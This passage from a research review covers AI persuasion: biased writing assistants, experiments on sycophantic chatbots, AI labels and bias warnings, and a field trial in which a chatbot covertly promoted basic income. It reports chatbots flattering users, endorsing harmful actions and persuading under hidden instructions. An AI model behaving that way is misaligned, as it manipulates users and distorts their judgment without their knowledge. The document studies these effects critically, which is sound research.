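### What tools do without a built-in bias

Researchers deliberately built a strong bias into the autocomplete experiments. In the 2023 study, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. The results show that people are susceptible to one-sided suggestions, but they can't show how much the writing tools in everyday email and word processors shift opinions. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, defends the approach in Scientific American, calling deliberately built-in bias "a very plausible scenario", and the Grok episode of 2025 supports his view.

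*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which American voters discussed a policy issue with a language model. Models instructed to argue for one side shifted attitudes by over 10 percentage points more than the same models without those instructions. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the data ruled out even the smallest shift the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful.

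This may seem surprising, because all the models leaned Democratic overall when the researchers made them answer an opinion survey. But a forced choice between "support" and "oppose" brings out a lean that may not appear in an ordinary answer. Other language models rated 81% of ChatGPT's replies to real users' political questions as neutral. The experiment tested conversations, though, so its result may not apply to writing assistants, which have to continue a sentence even when a neutral continuation would sound odd.

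Ordinary assistants change how a writer's opinion comes across. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political issues. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote its own version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph, with no instruction to favour a side. Participants could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

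Readers, who didn't know AI was involved, rated the writers of the AI versions as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. They also found the writers more alike. Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, but pop-up warnings that this could happen made them no more likely to edit the text or choose their own version.

Changing the tool worked better than warning its users. When the researchers had the system pick the version closest to the writer's own stance, the added extremity fell by about half. But writers then preferred the AI version less often, in 49% of cases rather than 59%, perhaps partly because the text seemed less confident and clear. A company that wants people to like its writing assistant therefore has little reason to make this change.

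An assistant that makes writers on all sides sound more extreme need not move average opinion in either direction. It could still affect readers, who shifted 1.4 points more towards the positions in the AI versions than towards those in the human-written paragraphs. Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the writers' own opinions became more extreme after approving the stronger text, as self-persuasion would predict.

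## Experiments on chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot can influence people by backing the views they already hold, even when it isn't promoting a view that someone else has chosen. Suppose a man writes that he skipped his sister's birthday dinner because he was tired, and that she is making a fuss about nothing. The chatbot replies that rest matters and that he set a healthy boundary. If his sister described the same evening, it would tell her that he had let her down. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users whether or not what they say has merit. Agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic, so one reply is rarely enough to show that a chatbot is sycophantic.

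A chatbot can contradict a user's words and still be sycophantic by approving of the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The researchers call this social sycophancy, and it is harder to check than agreement with a false fact.

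### How training on approval produces agreement

In post-training, developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose answers that agree with them slightly more often than the quality of those answers deserves, the chatbot will learn to agree with users, even if nobody intended it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people's recorded preferences can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful.

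Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a chatbot's flattery comes from training data and from what developers optimise for, so it doesn't require the self-interest that usually motivates human flatterers. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy*, an article from a research group at MIT, that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after people noticed that it agreed with almost anything, including risky business ideas.

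### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. When people asked for general advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models did so 48% more often, which apparently means percentage points and would put their rate at about 87%. The models also endorsed 47% of actions that could harm the user or someone else, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side, which left fewer than a third of a typical model's replies. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the excluded replies in different ways.

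The most widely quoted result comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models found the writer not at fault in 51% of cases. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared about half the writers. The result shows that the models often disagreed with the community, but not that a tendency to agree with users was the reason.

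Naveed and Fain used a cleaner test, in which users stated their own view before asking a question with two possible answers. A model unaffected by the user's view would match it about half the time, but GPT-5.4-mini matched it in 72% to 80% of cases. In another test, a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to factual questions. The model ended with 60% of its answers correct, compared with 82% when instructed to put accuracy first. It did equally well with and without those instructions on a general knowledge test without pressure, so the difference came from giving in to the user rather than knowing less.

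Researchers also disagree about which humans chatbots should be compared with. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who objected that online commenters and experts may not represent ordinary social life, where people flatter one another too. Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right comparison depends on the role a chatbot plays. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because users often take a chatbot to be a neutral outsider. It is still not known whether a chatbot takes a user's side more often than a close friend would.

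### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after the sycophantic replies than after the disapproving ones. All the scales had a maximum of 7.

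| Rating | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. One possible reason is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

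The main difficulty is that the live conversations compared a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes their instructions. The sycophantic chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the merits of the case. The one-point gap could therefore mean that flattery made people more self-righteous, that criticism made them humbler, or both. The researchers had considered a neutral chatbot, but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

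A later study suggests that criticism accounts for some of the gap. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic with neutral chatbots in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral one did. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so this result and the earlier one can both be true.

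The title of Cheng and colleagues' paper also overstates the evidence by using the word "dependence". Participants said they would be more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions, but the experiments did not measure whether they did.

### More extreme political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked about gun control with GPT-4o. Some used a version that affirmed their view, some used one that questioned it, and others used the ordinary version. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

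The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones did the opposite. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking with a sycophantic chatbot. They thought the sycophantic chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one was highly biased, so they probably weren't wary of the sycophantic one.

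The third experiment tested facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, and others only validated or disagreed. Rathje and colleagues found that the change in attitudes came from one-sided facts, while the enjoyment came from validation. Factual claims also seemed to matter more than warmth in the persuasion experiments. Removing the compliments from a chatbot's replies might therefore make them less pleasant without making them less one-sided.

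*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes, however, that the ordinary models in these experiments had no effect on attitudes. The results show the effect of instructing a chatbot to take the user's side, which is a stronger treatment than most users get.

### Whether ordinary chatbots push people further apart

If sycophantic advice moves people further in the direction they already favour, people who start on opposite sides should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest money and how much tax someone owes. Each participant faced ten of these decisions and said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they either had no chat, talked with an ordinary chatbot or talked with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

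The main measure, which the researchers call divergence, is the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. For example, suppose that without a chatbot the people leaning towards generosity give $2.00 on average and the others give $1.00. If they give $1.90 and $1.10 after a chat, divergence has fallen from $1.00 to 80 cents. To combine the tasks, the researchers expressed every choice in standard deviations and calculated

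change in divergence = (effect on people leaning up) − (effect on people leaning down).

The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 SD and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103 SD. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.216 SD, about a fifth of the gap without a chat, even though 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

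The more sycophantic chatbot gave 77% supporting considerations, and the narrowing almost disappeared. But the gap did not widen compared with no chat at all (the change was −0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero). Sycophancy therefore made a difference only by cancelling the moderating effect of an ordinary conversation. Participants also reported how confident they were that the best choice lay on the side they had first favoured. The ordinary chatbot did not reliably change the gap in confidence between the two groups.

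Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people gain information from a chatbot and discount the slant they have come to expect. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 SD. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than less frequent users did, as one would expect if experience teaches people to discount flattery. But frequent users may differ in other ways, since experience with AI was not randomly assigned.

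The paper concludes that AI advice tends to improve judgment, but the evidence supports this well only for tasks with correct answers. Giving $1.90 instead of $2.00, for example, is not obviously a better decision. Most of the tasks also concerned money or numbers and involved much less pride than a quarrel with a sister would. The researchers acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved.

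The result probably isn't due to the chatbot being unusually frank. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading ones from September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the chatbot in the experiment. Sycophancy has shown no significant upward trend since 2024.

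### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

A single conversation can't show whether flattery changes how people feel about their friends and family, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 Americans. They compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one, and removed validating language from the neutral replies in a second pass. This makes it easier to tell the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism.

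The first study found that people want emotional support and recognition much more from those close to them than from AI. In the second, people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic chatbot or the neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher on emotional support and recognition, but not on practical advice. In the third, people who used the sycophantic chatbot expected that being understood by a confidant would take slightly more effort (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

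In the fourth study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

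People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think that the chatbot raised people's standards for human company. The neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation between feeling understood and satisfaction. The main comparisons are also between chatbots, so they do not show whether sycophantic advice left people less satisfied than no chatbot would have.

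Several feared effects did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group spent about as much time with others, felt about as understood by them and showed no less intellectual humility. They also did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person, unlike participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. The three weeks slightly changed how people felt about their relationships but caused no detectable withdrawal from them. Small shifts could still matter across hundreds of millions of users, and nobody knows whether they would grow over a year.

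### What users like and what helps them

In the fifth study, 500 people talked briefly with all three kinds of chatbot, which were unlabelled, and chose one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

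Cheng and colleagues argue that such preferences give companies little reason to reduce sycophancy, because it brings people back even as it distorts their judgment. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version told to put accuracy first scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and people also found it less respectful and less trustworthy. A company that relied on these ratings would reject the version that had best resisted false claims in the earlier tests.

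But users do not seem to want ever more flattery. In the same study, two versions instructed to be more sycophantic got no better ratings than the ordinary one, although with about 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Chatbots may already agree with users about as much as users like, which would give companies a reason to keep agreement at that level rather than increase it.

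Chatbot behavior that users like isn't always bad for them. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people revise emails with the same four versions, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version gave the feedback. In the policy discussions, the four versions also changed people's opinions about equally often. The clearest difference was that people lost confidence in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% with the ordinary one. Whether that is a benefit depends on whether their confidence was justified.

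Some researchers object that people sometimes need support. Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers in LaMontagne's article, compares a chatbot to a friend whose advice is easier to accept when it is given kindly. Meng warns in a letter that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic. Du and colleagues in effect reply that sycophancy only imitates the outward signs of empathy, which requires an effort to understand someone's situation.

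The experiments partly support this distinction. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies but kept the verdict the same, people felt no more in the right after a warm reply than after a neutral one. A chatbot could therefore be kind to the man who missed the dinner and still ask how his sister felt. But kindness may not fully replace agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions about tone, and people still felt better understood by the one that took their side.

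A person who wrongly blames herself for a friend's cruelty may need to hear that she did nothing wrong, and a chatbot that tells her so is right. In the experiments on real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, so they couldn't distinguish such people from those who owed someone an apology. They also recruited participants from the general public, so the results provide little evidence about people with delusions, for whom validation may be far more dangerous.

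## Experiments on trust, labels and warnings

Hovland and Weiss found that people tend to discount what a distrusted source tells them, at least at first. If people treat chatbots the same way, telling them that they are talking to an AI, or that the AI is biased, might protect them. Researchers test this by keeping the chatbot's instructions the same and changing only what participants believe about it.

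### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

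In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought a chatbot couldn't hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance, so they may have seen little point in objecting. Because the label was assigned at random, the results show that people's beliefs about their partner affected both how much they argued and how much they were persuaded. They don't by themselves show that arguing less made people easier to persuade, because people who are starting to agree also have less to argue about.

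Tormala and Lu similarly found that people were more open to messages they disagreed with if they thought an AI had written them, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them (Stanford University, 2025). In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people who believed their opponent was an AI also moved further towards their opponent's position. But they had formed that belief themselves, and a fluent argument may have both persuaded them and made them suspect an AI.

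Experiments on false beliefs have not found this advantage for AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each of 955 participants held. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the label made no detectable difference. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote something showing they thought the expert was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

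*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes a similar experiment on false political beliefs. Participants thought they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson, but ChatGPT wrote all the replies. The expert label increased belief change, but the ChatGPT label did not.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected a chatbot to reduce these beliefs more when it was labelled as an AI, but it reduced them less. Their 554 British and American participants had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, and all but the control group discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 points among those who believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The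 researchers had added typing delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make the chatbot seem human. People rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, which may explain some of the difference.

The researchers may also have widened the gap by excluding 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 182 in that group. If those 87 had been included and had not changed their minds at all, the group's average drop would have been about 9 points instead of 13. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the result could depend on excluding people who saw through the deception.

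### Why the label results differ

The results probably disagree in part because the tasks differ. No fact settles when to exercise, so the outcome may depend on whether people bother to defend their preference. People who believe a conspiracy theory get specific evidence against it, and that evidence is equally strong whoever delivers it.

The experiments also differed in who the supposed human was. Tomaino's compared the AI with an ordinary participant, while Boissin and colleagues' compared it with an expert, whose authority might have offset any advantage of the AI label. Goel's result for the expert label fits this explanation. But the supposed students and trainees in Ballot and colleagues' study had little authority, and they still did better than the AI. The researchers suggest that people are warier of AI when their own health is at stake, or that they have become warier of chatbots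 in general since the earlier study. Testing this would take an experiment that used the same labels for questions of taste, politics and health.

The studies are also hard to compare because they measured different things. Ballot and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had looked for flaws in the replies, and found no reliable difference between the labels. Someone can look for flaws without typing an objection, so this result does not directly contradict Tomaino's finding that people argue less with an AI.

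Telling people that a political message comes from an AI has made little difference to how persuasive it is. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* compared chatbots that identified themselves as human with ones that identified themselves as AI. Their persuasiveness differed by 0.00 scale points immediately and 0.02 after five weeks, both well within the margin of error. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no effect from adding an AI label to written policy messages. It suggests that people find logical, factual text credible whatever its source, and that a label might matter more for personal stories.

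Less trusted advisers can also be just as persuasive. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday moral dilemmas. A survey that finds low trust in AI therefore doesn't show that people will ignore AI advice.

### Telling people that a chatbot favours the other party

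A notice about political bias gives people a more specific reason for doubt. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested such notices on 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens.

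| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 |
| General notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral | About 1.17 |
| Notice that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to the other party | 0.86 |

The strongest message, which told participants that the chatbot might be biased against their side, reduced the average correction by 28% (uncertainty interval 16% to 40%), so most of the effect remained. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34% of those who saw no message gave it up entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest one.

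The general notice had almost no effect on persuasion. The earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, contains its full text, which was fairly reassuring. It mentioned diverse training data and companies' efforts to reduce bias, and included a request to treat the chatbot's answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The figures are consistent with a reduction in persuasion of up to about a sixth, but not with one as large as the 28% from the strongest message.

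People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they simply dismissed what the chatbot told them. In Tomaino's experiments, by contrast, people argued less and were persuaded more. Together, these results suggest that what people believe about a chatbot matters partly because it affects whether they argue with it.

Pennycook (2025) reported in a talk that conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs when the researchers labelled the AI as partisan. This fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, since a chatbot that loses a quarter of its effect can still change many minds. Neither result shows what would happen if people heard politicians they trust say for years that a particular chatbot was against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested one model in one short conversation, and the notices came from researchers.

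### Warning people that chatbots can persuade

Science News reports that people who are familiar with how AI models work are less easily persuaded by them. These people may also differ from others in many other ways, so this doesn't show that teaching people about AI would protect them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a very short AI literacy lesson in two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans.

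The lesson was a few sentences shown on a screen before the conversation. It said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can have motives other than providing accurate information. It also warned that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and that they may present information selectively and emphasise one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 tried to change people's views on building denser housing. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 topics, including gun background checks, the death penalty and support for Israel. The chatbot argued against the participant's initial view. For people near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose the chatbot's side at random. Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%.

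The estimate that warnings cut the shift by "about half" may be too high. When the researchers combined the results in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, compared with an average shift of 8.4 points without a warning. That suggests a reduction of roughly a quarter, but the two averages weight the experiments differently, so their ratio is only a rough guide. The percentages are also unstable because the second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and warning. If a small group happens to shift a lot without a warning, the warning will look more effective.

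The percentage could also be too low, because some of the 8.4 points may be regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. The evidence that the warning reduced persuasion is good, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot had been told to argue for. Adding this made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. Perhaps people could tell which side the chatbot was on after a reply or two anyway.

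This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, which found that telling people the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference to its effect on conspiracy beliefs. But that experiment was too small to reliably detect even a halving of the effect, so it could easily have missed a reduction like the one Orchinik and Rand report. The subject may also matter. Learning that a chatbot is one-sided about the minimum wage reminds people that there are good arguments on the other side, but there may be no comparably good arguments that the Moon landing was faked.

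### Discernment or general distrust

A warning that makes chatbots less persuasive is useful only if it reduces the influence of false information more than that of accurate information. Suppose an accurate chatbot and a misleading one each shift beliefs by 10 points. A warning that cuts both shifts to 5 points has made people more distrustful of both chatbots, while one that cuts the accurate chatbot's shift to 9 and the misleading one's to 3 has made people more discerning.

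DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that a warning can stop accurate information from persuading people. Their chatbot was instructed to be truthful and argue for expert consensus, so the persuasion that the warning prevented was mostly correction of misconceptions. It's debatable whether every view they tested was a misconception, since how a government should respond to financial trouble is partly a political judgment. The strongest message also lowered general trust in chatbots by 0.10 SD and willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge one's opinions by 0.20 SD. The experiment had no misleading chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether the message would have reduced persuasion by falsehoods even more.

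Orchinik and Rand's warning did not reliably reduce trust in generative AI. The estimated drop was 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the interval excludes a drop of more than about 2.4 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted at political persuasion. But someone who still trusts AI for recipes may reject everything it claims about immigration, true or false. The experiments used contested issues with reasonable arguments on both sides and did not compare accurate with inaccurate claims, so, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not test whether the warning made people better at telling the two apart.

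Four experiments without warnings provide more direct evidence on true and false advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions with a correct answer, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser whose earlier advice had been always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

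With this feedback, people accepted a reliable chatbot's advice 67% of the time and an unreliable one's 21% of the time. Without it, they accepted the reliable chatbot's advice 38% of the time and the unreliable one's 48%. The people without feedback did not learn to distrust a chatbot that was consistently wrong, which suggests that experience alone does little to protect people who can't check the answers.

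Even with feedback, people seemed to learn more about how far to trust the adviser than about how to judge its arguments. In the last experiment, the adviser's final answer was equally likely to be right or wrong, whatever its record. GPT-5 persuaded people in 90% of these final conversations after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. But it persuaded them 78% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 63% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. People may find it easier to lower their trust in a chatbot as a whole than to spot which of its claims are false.

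### What disclosure can do in different settings

A label that only identifies a chatbot as an AI is unlikely to protect people much from political persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* concludes that reducing persuasion should not be the main reason for requiring such labels. Tomaino's results suggest that a label could even make people less likely to object in everyday choices about what to eat or watch. For health beliefs, a label may make people more cautious, which would give someone who wants to mislead them a reason to pass the chatbot off as human. Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves may therefore prevent deception about identity without reducing their influence much.

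Warnings about one-sidedness are more promising for political conversations, if they are explicit. The reassuring notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, which resembles a standard disclaimer, had no detectable effect. Disclosing the chatbot's aim probably does little to weaken debunking, so a health agency could explain what its chatbot is trying to do and still correct false beliefs. Writing assistants are a harder case because general warnings failed there.

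In all these experiments, people saw the warning immediately before a conversation, when they were likely to read it. They may soon stop reading a notice that appears every day. Anyone who sets up a chatbot to persuade people covertly has no reason to warn them, so the warning would have to come from someone else, such as a school or the platform where the chatbot runs. People would then have to remember it when the conversation turned to politics.

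## Trials over days and weeks of ordinary use

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers gave people a topic and paid them to discuss it. That design can't show how often a chatbot would get the chance to influence someone using it to plan a holiday or check a tax rule. To find out, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service and ran it with thousands of American voters from June to October 2026.

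### The eight-week trial

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The service resembled ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and it ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could import their stored preferences. For four weeks, participants did small tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, to get familiar with the chatbot before the main test.

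The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Another 1,106 used the unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

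The chatbot's hidden instructions were to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, for example when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The topic suited this approach because few Americans have firm views on basic income and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

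| Difference from the control group | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a hypothetical ballot proposal (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| "The chatbot was trying to persuade me" (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| "The chatbot felt biased" (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

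The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It was statistically significant in the planned one-sided test, but the weekly surveys, which included one of the three attitude questions, showed no detectable effect in any week.

### How often the topic came up

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then put an economics story at the top of the daily news digest and added suggested conversation starters about money and the economy. Over the remaining three weeks, the share who had come across basic income rose to 60%. The researchers estimate that this would have taken 11 more weeks at the earlier pace.

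Even so, the chatbot raised the topic in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Every group got the same new features, so the comparison between groups was still fair. But without those features, a company with an equally discreet chatbot would probably reach less than 60% of users in eight weeks. Most other political topics would also give the chatbot fewer chances to raise them. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

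### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

The two steps of persuasion, exposure and acceptance, make it possible to work out how much of the gap comes from people who never heard the argument. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% partly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing for its side. If hearing the argument in passing had worked as well as an open conversation, the average effect would have been

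0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD.

The observed effect was 0.034 SD, less than a fifth of that. Dividing it by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD per person reached, compared with 0.36 SD for an open conversation. About half the people never heard the argument, which accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of about five comes from the argument's smaller effect on those who heard it. Velez and colleagues stress how rarely persuasive conversations occur, but by this calculation the weakness of the messages mattered more. The estimate of 0.07 is uncertain (interval 0.00 to 0.14), but even 0.14 is well under half the effect of an open conversation.

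The calculation assumes that the hidden instructions changed attitudes only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If vaguer mentions also changed minds, the effect of each real argument was smaller still. The calculation also assumes that the instructions made nobody less likely to hear the argument, which is safe because under 1% of people in the other groups heard it at all. The prediction of 0.18 SD assumes that the people reached would have responded to an open conversation like everyone else. They may not have, since people who often discuss money and work with a chatbot could have firmer or weaker opinions about basic income.

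One likely reason for the weak effect is that the chatbot wrote a median of only 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation, while it wrote 212 words in a typical open one. Timing may also have contributed, because people answered the questions minutes after the open conversation but often weeks after a covert one. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on each person reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure but only two-fifths of the open effect. This comparison is weaker evidence because people's own use of the chatbot determined who was in that group.

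The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but the top third were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence about whether repetition works, because if every conversation had added the same small amount of persuasion, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which the trial was too small to detect reliably.

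Hiding the chatbot's aim does not by itself seem to prevent persuasion. In the third week, before the main test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half got a version with hidden instructions to present social media as good for mental health, and half got a balanced one. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and by nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer detectable. The aim was as well hidden as in the main trial, but here participants had a whole conversation about the topic.

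### What users noticed

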